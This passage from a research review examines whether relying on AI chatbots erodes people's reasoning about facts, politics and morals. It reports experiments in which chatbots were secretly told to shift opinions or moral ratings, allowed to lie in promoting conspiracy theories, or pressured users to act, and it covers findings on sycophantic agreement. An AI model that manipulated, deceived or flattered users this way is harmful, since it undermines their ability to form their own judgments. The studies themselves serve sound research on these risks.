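People may also be harder to persuade about politics than about physics, because they often have firm views already. Jones and colleagues found that advisers did better when arguing for the truth only if the participant was initially very confident. Confidence may therefore help people resist false arguments in particular. But all the questions in that study had correct answers, and Shaw and Nave list moral judgment among the subjects that researchers still need to test.

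### Would people follow a person just as readily?

Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, argue that cognitive surrender is nothing new. Patients accept a doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning, and employees accept a colleague's recommendation because he sounds confident. They expect people would have behaved much the same way if Shaw and Nave had replaced the chatbot with a confident human. Shaw and Nave can't rule this out, because none of their participants had a human adviser.

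In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, chatbots persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The human advisers were other participants, not experts, so they may have argued less well. People still usually followed the human advisers, which supports the critics' view that deferring to an AI differs from deferring to a person only in degree.

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues think AI can influence people more deeply than a consultation would. They cite an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people who made simulated medical diagnoses with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after losing access to it. This is a reason to worry about adopting answers uncritically, but a biased human teacher could presumably have the same effect.

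Shaw and Nave reply that a human expert knows one field and is often unavailable, while an AI will answer questions on any subject, at any hour, with almost no effort from the user. Their critics consider this another difference in degree. It still matters to the erosion argument, because only a source that answers on every subject could take away most of a person's practice at reasoning. Whether deferring to an AI is justified is a separate question.

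### Handing over judgment in real conversations

People in an experiment have little reason to care about the answer to a bat-and-ball problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar behaviour in 1.5 million conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team searched for conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They call this "disempowerment potential."

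To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated each of the three risks in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. In tests, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. With only four levels, that is a lenient standard, since a model that rated every moderate case as severe would meet it.

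Severe ratings were rare. The most common, for false beliefs, applied to 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe ratings for value judgments and for actions were rarer still, but each applied to more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe ratings of any kind were much more common in some areas of life:

| Topic | Conversations rated moderate or severe |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
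| Society and culture | about 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| Software development | under 1% |

Software made up about 40% of all the conversations, which helps to explain the low overall rates.

In conversations rated moderate or severe for value judgments, nearly all users had asked for a moral verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong" or "who is right." Claude often gave one, for example by calling a user's partner toxic or telling the user to leave, and users rarely disagreed. Shaw and Nave saw similar behavior in the laboratory, but these users' moral questions have no answer key.

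These rates don't show how often people adopt AI verdicts on contested questions. A moderate rating for value judgments required someone to rely on Claude for them regularly, and a severe one required statements like "I only trust your ethical guidance." The voter asked one question and acted on the answer, so her conversation would probably have rated mild at most. But many conversations rated moderate or severe may have done no harm. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation and usually couldn't tell what the person did next. They found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgment, but they could have confirmed one only if the user had expressed regret in the same conversation. They also didn't measure people's ability to reason, and they point out that someone can act against their own values and still be able to judge for themselves.

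Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have been handing over more of their judgment, or different people may have been leaving ratings. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average, so training a chatbot to please users might encourage them. The researchers also tested a model of the kind Anthropic uses to score answers during training. Selecting the answers it scored highest had little effect on the potential for disempowerment.

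## Judging disputed factual claims with and without AI

Many disputed factual claims can be marked right or wrong, unlike moral verdicts. Suppose a friend tells the voter that a neighbouring state's minimum-wage rise closed a thousand restaurants, and a chatbot tells her that the figure is invented. Her belief about those restaurants is now more accurate, but she may be no better at catching the next invented figure on her own. To test both accuracy and skill, researchers have to measure what people believe after using the AI and then how well they judge new claims without it.

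### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that AI can correct beliefs comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence for it, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. Each person then spent about eight minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot argued against the theory and answered their evidence for some people, and discussed something unrelated with the rest.

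The debunking conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, which would lower a belief rating of 80 to 64. In the first of the two experiments, the researchers asked participants again after ten days and two months, and belief had not significantly recovered.

Some of the original figures were wrong, but the main finding looks sound. The journal Science warned readers about the paper in 2026 because the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data, as Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September. Their main analyses now include 2,044 believers, down from 2,190, and still show a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also said that he and his students had reproduced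 the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

Later experiments suggest that people were responding to evidence, not just accepting a machine's word. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations with an AI reduced their confidence in those claims more than a simple statement that the claims were incorrect did. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, describe follow-up work in which the effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade people without offering counterevidence. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports that the effect did not depend on whether people thought they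 were talking to a machine or a person. These results look less like cognitive surrender than those of Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments do.

But people can respond to evidence without being good at judging it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans talk to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. The chatbot could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people rated it as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy than when it argued against it. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Whether people ended up with more accurate beliefs therefore depended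 largely on whether the chatbot was honest, which is a good reason to want people to be able to check its claims.

The 2024 experiments gave one hint of a broader benefit. After the debunking conversations, participants' average belief in 15 widespread conspiracy theories also fell by about three points out of 100, although they had not discussed most of them. They may have learned something about weighing such theories, or they may just have become warier of conspiracy theories in general, which would lower their scores without making them better at telling true claims from false ones.

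### A month of checking news with a chatbot

Rani and colleagues tested people's own ability to tell real news from fake. Over four weeks, 67 people attended three sessions in which they judged news items, each a headline with a picture. In each session they first judged four items alone, then discussed the same items with a chatbot (GPT-4o with web search) and judged them again, and finally judged new items alone. The researchers had removed the items that the chatbot misclassified, so following its advice was a good strategy.

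People were about 21 percentage points more accurate after talking to the chatbot than before. When they started with the wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations. But on the new items at the end of each session, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI "may ultimately degrade long-term misinformation detection abilities."

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems. Each person judged only four new items at the end of a session, so a fall of 15.3 points amounts to about 0.6 more wrong answers per person. Both scores also come from tests taken right after a conversation with the chatbot. Scores from the start of a session, before people had used the chatbot that day, are a better measure of lasting skill. Those scores fell by 6.8 points between week 0 and week 4, but the plausible range runs from a fall of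 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no change.

Rani and colleagues think that fatigue or a short-lived dependence on the chatbot could explain part of the steeper fall. The sessions lasted about 40 minutes. The first ended with four items to judge and the later ones with six, two of them repeats, so some people may have been bored by the third session.

Boredom doesn't explain all of the results, however. People became worse at spotting fakes but recognised real news about as well as before, whereas bored people who guess should get worse at both. Rani and colleagues suggest that people stopped scrutinising suspicious items because they had come to trust the AI to do it. But if they had only become less suspicious, they should also have accepted more of the real items, and they didn't. Another possibility is that the fakes in the last session were harder to spot, since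 the study had only 49 items to divide among its sessions. The study had no comparison group that judged the same items on the same schedule without a chatbot, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

The study does offer some support for the erosion argument's premise that people don't notice what they are losing, or at least what they are failing to gain. Over the month, 18 of the 67 participants went from being sceptical to believing that the AI was teaching them to identify false information, but the group as a whole did not get better at judging claims unaided.

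### A verdict, a guided tour or a search

Churina and colleagues' trial of Althea had the comparison groups that Rani and colleagues lacked. It compared two versions of Althea, one that gave a finished verdict and one that guided users' exploration, with searching alone and with reading unrelated news. Users of the guided version could, for example, look up a source's reputation or read the strongest arguments on each side, and the system prompted them to give their own view as they went.

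| Group | Accuracy straight after the session | Same claims, ten days later | Unseen claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with evidence | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Searching alone | 73.2% | not tested | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

Both AI groups did very well at first, but most of their advantage was gone ten days later. They were still eight or nine points ahead of the news readers on the claims they had already checked.

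The correction lasted much better in the conspiracy experiments. One likely reason is that those participants had chosen a theory they believed, and the chatbot answered their own reasons for believing it. Althea's users were checking rumours that most of them probably didn't care about, such as whether the language app Duolingo had apologised for calling J.K. Rowling "mean," so they had little reason to remember the answer.

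The unseen claims test skill, and on these the AI groups scored about the same as people who had only read unrelated news. A session with Althea therefore had no measurable lasting effect, good or bad, on how well people judged new claims. The margin of error is about eight points in either direction, so the researchers could have missed a modest gain or loss.

The guided version didn't fully withhold the verdict, so the two AI groups' similar scores don't show that withholding it makes no difference. In a sample conversation, Althea offers an interim conclusion of its own and then displays the rating "True" from the fact-checking site Snopes. Churina and colleagues acknowledge that users of the guided version also received a verdict, only later. Their trial therefore didn't test how well people do when they explore the evidence with an AI but have to reach the conclusion entirely by themselves.

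### How good is the evidence for searching alone?

People who had searched for themselves judged 77.1% of the unseen claims correctly, about 16 to 18 percentage points more than the other groups. AI verdicts leave people no worse than before, but if searching caused that difference, people who rely on them instead of searching miss a chance to get better at judging claims.

The search group is the weakest part of the trial because the researchers added it later without randomising. The searchers resembled the other participants in age, gender, education and party, but they could have differed in ways nobody measured.

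Only 45.8% of the searchers came back after ten days, compared with 67 to 75% of the other groups, and those who did may have been unusually diligent. They had scored somewhat higher in the first session than those who didn't return (75.8% against 71.0%), though that could be chance. To test how much this mattered, Churina and colleagues assumed that the missing searchers would all have been low scorers, and removed enough of the top scorers to match the other groups' return rates. The searchers' average fell to between 63 and 67%, which was still higher than the other groups' averages, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

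There is also little sign that the searchers improved. Those who returned got 75.8% right in the first session, when they could search, and 77.1% ten days later, when they were supposed to judge unaided. It is odd that their accuracy didn't fall without the internet. They may have learned enough to make up for it. But they were taking an online survey, and in the first session the researchers had told them to use whatever tools they normally would, so some may have kept searching in the second. The researchers also didn't record which sources people consulted, so some searchers may have used an AI chatbot in the first session.

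The result is still worth following up. It fits with experiments by Melumad and Yun, in which people learned more from web search than from AI summaries, and with older research showing that people remember answers better when they produce them themselves. A trial that randomised everyone at the start and recorded what they looked up would be much more convincing.

### When searching makes things worse

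Other researchers have found that searching online can mislead people. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, some true and some false. The researchers encouraged people to search online before judging, then compared their answers with the ones they had given earlier or with those of people who hadn't searched. Professional fact-checkers determined which articles were false.

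In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false articles. The increase was 5.7 percentage points in the first experiment and 10.7 in the last, which required people to use Google. In the second, people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false.

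For the last experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded people's search results with a browser extension. People whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites were more likely to believe the false article than people who didn't search, but people who saw only very reliable sites were not. This comparison isn't randomised, because the results depended partly on what each person typed, but the searches make it plausible that the unreliable results increased belief. One false article warned of an "engineered famine." No searches for "famine" without the word "engineered" returned an unreliable site, while 63% of those that included it did. Reliable outlets rarely use the phrase, so people who copied it from the article mostly found other sites telling the same story.

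Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the last. So searching seems to have made them more trusting in general. For someone who reads equal numbers of true and false articles, the two effects would largely cancel out.

These findings appear to conflict with the trial of Althea, in which searchers beat news readers by 14 points straight after the session. The likeliest explanation is that searchers in that trial could often find a professional's answer, because Churina and colleagues took their claims from fact-checking organisations. Aslett and colleagues mostly used articles that were two or three days old, before fact-checkers had published anything about them. Time alone doesn't solve this problem, because fact-checkers never review most false stories. Searching was almost as harmful when Aslett and colleagues repeated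 the experiment three to six months later.

A smaller study also suggests that searching helps when good answers are available. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching online. But the study had no group that rated the videos twice without searching, so some people may have become more critical just by reflecting.

Aslett and colleagues measured whether searching helps someone judge the article in front of her, whereas the ten-day result on unseen claims in the Althea trial concerns whether having searched helps her judge something else later. A search that doesn't help her judge the article could still be good practice for later judgments, especially if she later finds out that it misled her.

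A chatbot might do better than a search engine on new claims. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that AI can counter conspiracy theories while they are still emerging. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes one such experiment, which began within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. But a chatbot that searches the web can be misled by the same pages that mislead people. When Churina and colleagues tested several tools on ten of their claims, Perplexity, an AI search engine, endorsed a hoax about a Chinese humanoid robot that could carry a pregnancy.

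### Claims on which the evidence conflicts

Most of the claims in these experiments were plainly true or plainly false. Claims with mixed evidence most resemble contested questions, and AI verdicts seem to be least reliable on them. Churina and colleagues tested Althea on a large set of claims that professionals had already checked, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Althea scored 0.68 on true claims and 0.80 on false ones, but only 0.23 on claims for which the evidence conflicted or was insufficient. The three other systems scored even lower on that last group. Newer models may have improved, but Churina and colleagues also found that every tool they compared, including ChatGPT running GPT-5, turned mixed claims into a simple verdict.

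This matters for the voter because many factual claims about the minimum wage are mixed. "The last rise cost jobs" might be true of teenagers in small towns and false of the state as a whole. If a chatbot tells her the claim is false, its answer is partly wrong and hides the conflicting evidence. She could have the skill to weigh that evidence and still not use it, because she doesn't know it exists.

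## What AI does to arguments and opinions on moral and political issues

Suppose a chatbot's argument for a higher minimum wage persuades a voter to change her mind. She may still reason as well as before, since good arguments should change people's minds. Her reasoning has eroded only if she has become worse at finding relevant considerations, judging sources or stating the other side's case, which could happen even if her opinion stayed the same.

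Most research on AI and opinion measures how much AI influences people's views. To detect erosion of their reasoning, researchers would have to test how well people argue when they no longer have the AI. It also matters whether the researchers told the AI to persuade, because the voter's chatbot was not told to when it answered her question.

### One-sided essays, neutral essays and missing arguments

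Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested whether it matters when people get access to an AI. They asked 393 US adults to imagine sitting on a city council. A company that had contaminated the local water was offering to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, including a government brochure and a campaign group's pamphlet, and wrote an essay defending their decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The model answered questions about the documents and had no instruction to persuade.

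Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgment of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for errors such as invented facts. The researchers measured one-sidedness as the difference between the numbers of arguments for and against the offer.

| Access to the AI | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Arguments, 30 minutes | One-sidedness, 30 minutes |
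|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 4.56 | 3.79 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 4.42 | 3.34 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 5.25 | 3.42 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 5.12 | 4.41 |

People in a hurry did best with the AI from the start, while people with plenty of time (30 minutes) did best if they began alone. Zhi and colleagues conclude that early access impaired the essays of people who had enough time, but none of the differences in essay score between the 30-minute groups was statistically significant. There is firmer evidence that extra time raised scores by three or four points for people who began alone and by about one point for people who began with the AI.

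The AI made some essays more balanced. Judging by the scores, 30-minute essays written without AI averaged nearly five arguments on one side and less than half an argument on the other. Essays by people who got the AI at the end averaged just over four and about one. But the chatbot had supplied much of this balance. Eight people who had argued only against the offer each added about two arguments in its favour, which had also appeared in the chatbot's replies. They may or may not look for the other side themselves next time. People who had the AI throughout were also worse at judging which documents to trust, getting 34% right compared with 44% for people without AI.

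An AI can also make an essay more balanced by leaving out the writer's conclusion. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini however they liked and gave the other 45 no AI. About half of the people with access relied on it heavily, which usually meant having it write at least 40% of the text. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among these heavy users than among people without AI. If 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, for example, about 51% of the heavy users' would have been.

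The researchers didn't tell the AI to steer anyone. They randomised access to it but not how much people used it, and people with no strong view about money may have been happier to let a chatbot write the essay. Light users wrote much like those who had no AI. A neutral essay doesn't mean its author is neutral, and "it depends" may be the best answer to a question about money and happiness. Still, heavy users said their essays sounded less like them, yet they were about as satisfied as everyone else with what they produced.

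In a second test, Abdulhai and colleagues avoided the problem of self-selection by having three AI models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. The models changed the meaning more than the students had in their own revisions, and tended to push different essays in the same direction, even when asked only to correct the grammar. One student had written that America might not be ready for these cars because the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the reason to say that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion, so the argument undermined itself.

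An AI can help a group discussion by raising points that everyone has missed. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, had groups of four or five people in the UK discuss online for ten minutes whether healthcare should use AI. In some groups, a GPT-based bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments drawn from a survey of 66 experts. Three times, it posted an argument that nobody had mentioned, beginning "Have you considered". The arguments included both benefits and risks, and the bot was not instructed to persuade.

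In the first experiment (1,786 participants), groups with the bot raised an average of 16.2 distinct arguments, about 10% more than the 14.7 raised by groups without it. In the second (2,611 participants), the increase ranged from 5% to 13%, depending on how the researchers labelled the bot. The researchers excluded the bot's own messages from the count but included any of its arguments that a participant repeated. Since the bot supplied three arguments, a gain of one or two could simply be participants repeating some of them. The researchers never had the groups discuss another topic without the bot, so we don't know whether anyone got better at thinking of arguments.

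### Persuasion on political issues

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, researchers found that AI could shift people's opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to argue for one side. The posts of people who used it moved towards that side, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards.

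In two experiments with 2,582 people, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) also found that biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*). The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

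Both teams told the assistant to favour a position, not to persuade its user. Someone who accepts a few suggested words at a time never sees a whole argument she could examine, so these shifts are harder to defend as responses to good reasons. But Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made their assistant strongly biased, and an ordinary one may have much less effect.

Chatbots can have large effects on people's opinions when researchers tell them to persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments, with 19,145 Americans in total, on whether seven models could change people's views on the minimum wage and immigration. In the first, four models argued against raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Opposition to the increase was 13.6 percentage points higher among people who had talked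 to a chatbot than among those who had not. A campaign advertisement tested in an earlier study had an effect of about six points, after the researchers adjusted for differences between the two samples.

In the second experiment, the models argued against whatever each participant already believed. On the minimum wage, they shifted opinion by these amounts:

| Model | Shift towards the chatbot's side, in percentage points |
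|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 3 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.7 |

Chen and colleagues measured opinions right after the conversation, so these shifts may have faded within days. Developers have since released stronger models, which may persuade people more.

The models persuaded both supporters and opponents of the increase, so people can't all have been moving towards the truth. They may still have reasoned well, since both sides have good arguments and someone who has mostly heard one side could reasonably shift on hearing the other. But participants did little of the arguing. In the second experiment, the median participant typed 68 words, while the chatbot typed 757.

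To see what had persuaded people, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations. Chatbots that cited more sources and figures were no more persuasive, and those that admitted uncertainty or trade-offs were less persuasive. Conversations were most persuasive when the chatbot urged people to act, for instance by calling their state representative. People seem to have responded more to pressure than to evidence. In the conspiracy dialogues, by contrast, the effect disappeared if the chatbot offered no counterevidence. But the persuasion may have come first, with the chatbot urging action only after the person had started to agree.

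A chatbot can also shift opinions without changing the facts. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with a chatbot running on GPT-4 Turbo. Every version gave the same accurate information, but the researchers told one to frame it in favour of spending less, another in favour of spending more, and a third neutrally. On average, people moved towards the position their chatbot favoured. Some moved away from it, including a third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts. This was an exploratory study of one issue, and about a third of the people recruited dropped out or completed too little to be counted. It does illustrate a risk for the voter, who could check every figure in a chatbot's answer and still not notice that its wording had determined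 how they weighed a lost job against a pay rise.

### When people argue back

People become harder to persuade if they suspect the chatbot of political bias. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to GPT-4.1 about an economic belief that they held but most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told the model to persuade participants of the economists' view while staying truthful. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, next to a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

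Without a warning, people's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share who abandoned the belief completely was 34% without the warning and 22% with it. The warned participants wrote more and argued with the chatbot more, rather than simply ignoring it.

This suggests that many people who go along with a chatbot could argue back if they had a reason to. But arguing more didn't bring these people closer to the experts' view. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the warning made them defend their party's side. If so, they were practising argument without weighing the evidence any better. Someone who, like Huemer, judges reasoning by whether it produces true beliefs would say the warning did harm, though someone who wants citizens to think for themselves might be less sure.

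### Moral judgments

Chatbots can apparently shift moral judgments as well as opinions about economics. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. Participants then had a series of five-minute conversations with Doubao 1.5 Pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. In half of the conversations, the researchers had secretly instructed the model to change the person's rating of an act, and in the other half it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

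| Chatbot's aim | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Stricter (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| None, neutral chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The changes were still there after two weeks. Teng and colleagues also write that the changes grew stronger, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

The design makes the size of the effect uncertain. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Unusually high or low ratings tend to move back towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, so some ratings would have moved in these directions anyway. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses ruled this explanation out. But the neutral conversations are a poor check on it, because the ratings paired with them started near the middle on average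 and had little room to move towards it. Those conversations also never mentioned the act, so comparing against them doesn't rule out that discussing it with anybody for five minutes would have had a similar effect.

Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which the researchers take as a sign that participants hadn't noticed its purpose. Noticing might not have protected them, since Teng and colleagues found that the biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias. Warnings did help people resist in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, perhaps because a suspicious person can argue back in a conversation but not with a suggested phrase.

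People may also follow an AI that isn't trying to change their minds, particularly if it gives reasons. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some participants joined a video call with six other people, all working for the researchers, and heard four of them give the same unpopular answer before their own turn. Others heard an "AI" give that answer, either without explanation or with a sentence or two of justification. The "AI" answers were scripted and recorded in a synthetic voice, with no real AI model involved.

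The researchers measured how far each person's answers were from the ones they heard, so a lower number means more conformity. The average was 1.12 for people who heard the human majority, 1.23 for those who heard the AI give answers with reasons, and 1.56 for those who heard it give answers without reasons. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. But 56% of the answers people gave aloud in front of the human majority differed from their private written answers, compared with under 3% in either AI group. People seem to have gone along with the other humans partly to avoid disapproval, while those who followed the AI were more likely to believe the answers they gave.

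Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons led people to revise their moral views. That would be a fairly respectable kind of influence, since someone who changes her mind for a stated reason can examine the reason. But the justifications were very short, for example that an option "preserves more lives." The researchers also didn't include a group that heard irrelevant or poor justifications, so participants may have weighed the reasons or simply found it reassuring that there were any.

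### Agreeable chatbots

Chatbots tend to flatter and agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. A common fear is that this will push people who disagree further apart, because chatbots will tell each of them that they are right. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 Americans and 30 kinds of decision. Most were economic, such as how much to save, but a few involved values, including whether to support a policy that raises household incomes by $5,000 and causes 10% inflation. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made some of their decisions after a short chat with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and the rest without one.

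The ordinary chatbot wasn't told to persuade people, but it was sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. Even so, the chats brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. When the researchers told the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning, much of this effect disappeared, but people still ended up no further apart than those who hadn't used a chatbot. Of 249 researchers who forecast the results, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

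Conlon and Schwardmann think that even a flattering chatbot tells people things they hadn't considered. This fits their finding that people made slightly more accurate decisions after a chat when the task had a right answer. On other tasks, people's decisions moved closer together, but nobody can say whether that was an improvement. People became more confident in those decisions too. The decisions may have converged simply because people drifted towards the chatbot's view, as the student essays all moved in one direction when AI revised them.

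It is also unclear how far the result applies to politics. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Steve Rathje and colleagues on four highly polarised political issues, in which standard chatbots had no effect on people's attitudes, while deliberately agreeable or disagreeable ones sometimes did. They also describe an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues, in which people who discussed a personal quarrel with a sycophantic AI were less willing to make amends than people who used an AI designed to avoid sycophancy. This experiment had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot makes quarrels worse. But agreement may be more harmful in quarrels than in the economic tasks, because the chatbot gets only one side of the story, whereas in the tasks it was given the whole problem.

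### Whether people lose the ability to argue

AI can clearly change what people write and think about contested questions within minutes, even when nobody has told it to persuade them. But there is very little evidence on whether it makes people worse at arguing. None of these researchers tested how well participants could argue about a new issue, without AI, days or weeks later. Even in their follow-up, Teng and colleagues asked only for ratings, so we can't tell whether people could still defend their moral judgments or had forgotten why they changed them.

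One comparison in Zhi and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing unaided argument. Some people had 30 minutes with the AI available only at the start, so they worked alone for the last 20. They produced just 0.3 more arguments that the chatbot hadn't mentioned than people with early access who had 10 minutes in total. Among people who got the AI at the end, those with 30 minutes produced 1.8 more than those with 10. Early access may have narrowed people's thinking for the rest of the session. But the documents contained a limited number of arguments, and people who had already heard several from the chatbot had fewer left to find themselves.

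Researchers could test this better by following people for months while some regularly asked an AI for verdicts and others worked through the same questions without AI. At the start and end, everyone would write unaided about an issue they hadn't discussed, and the researchers would count the opposing arguments each person raised and check how well each person judged the sources. They could do most of this with Zhi and colleagues' existing scoring method. Without such a trial, the case that AI verdicts erode people's ability to argue rests mostly on experiments with fractions, reading passages and coursework.

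## Whether depending on an AI differs in kind from depending on an expert

People who see reliance on AI verdicts as ordinary division of labour assume that depending on a chatbot is much like depending on a doctor or an economist. Philosophers have argued for decades about depending on other people, which they call epistemic dependence. The term means holding a belief based on reasons that someone or something else has and the believer lacks.

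### Most knowledge rests on other people's reasons

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that he can rationally believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence himself, if he has good reasons to think that other people have good reasons to believe it. Scientists rely on each other in the same way. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data. No single author could have done the experiment, and many of them wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a particular number.

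So dependence is not in itself a defect. Hardwig thinks that someone who insisted on working everything out alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs, and that a layperson who disagrees with a recognised expert should usually defer. He allows exceptions when the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. When the best experts disagree, he advises suspending judgment, much as Huemer does, or admitting that one's choice has no rational basis.

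Hardwig also points out that a chain of people relying on one another has to end with somebody who has the evidence. If a chatbot tells the voter what most economists expect a wage rise to do to jobs, the chain ends with the economists, and the chatbot only passes on their view. If it tells her that the wage should rise, perhaps no economist has weighed the question in that way, in which case the chain ends with the chatbot. Relying on the chatbot is harder to defend in the second case, which is the usual one when people ask for a verdict on a contested question.

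### Choosing between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can rationally choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert herself. The voter has this problem when the restaurant owners' economist and the union's economist contradict each other. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the voter could use: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, assessments of their expertise by qualified people (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. The voter could try to apply all five to a chatbot.

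If she can check an argument's premises and see that they support the conclusion, it doesn't matter whether a chatbot or an economist made it. Often she can't, because the premises concern statistical methods. Goldman thinks she may still learn something by watching a debate, since an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than a rival who answers none. But he warns that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, and a chatbot has both whichever side it argues. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the same models moved both supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage away from their views. A chatbot's skill in debate is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

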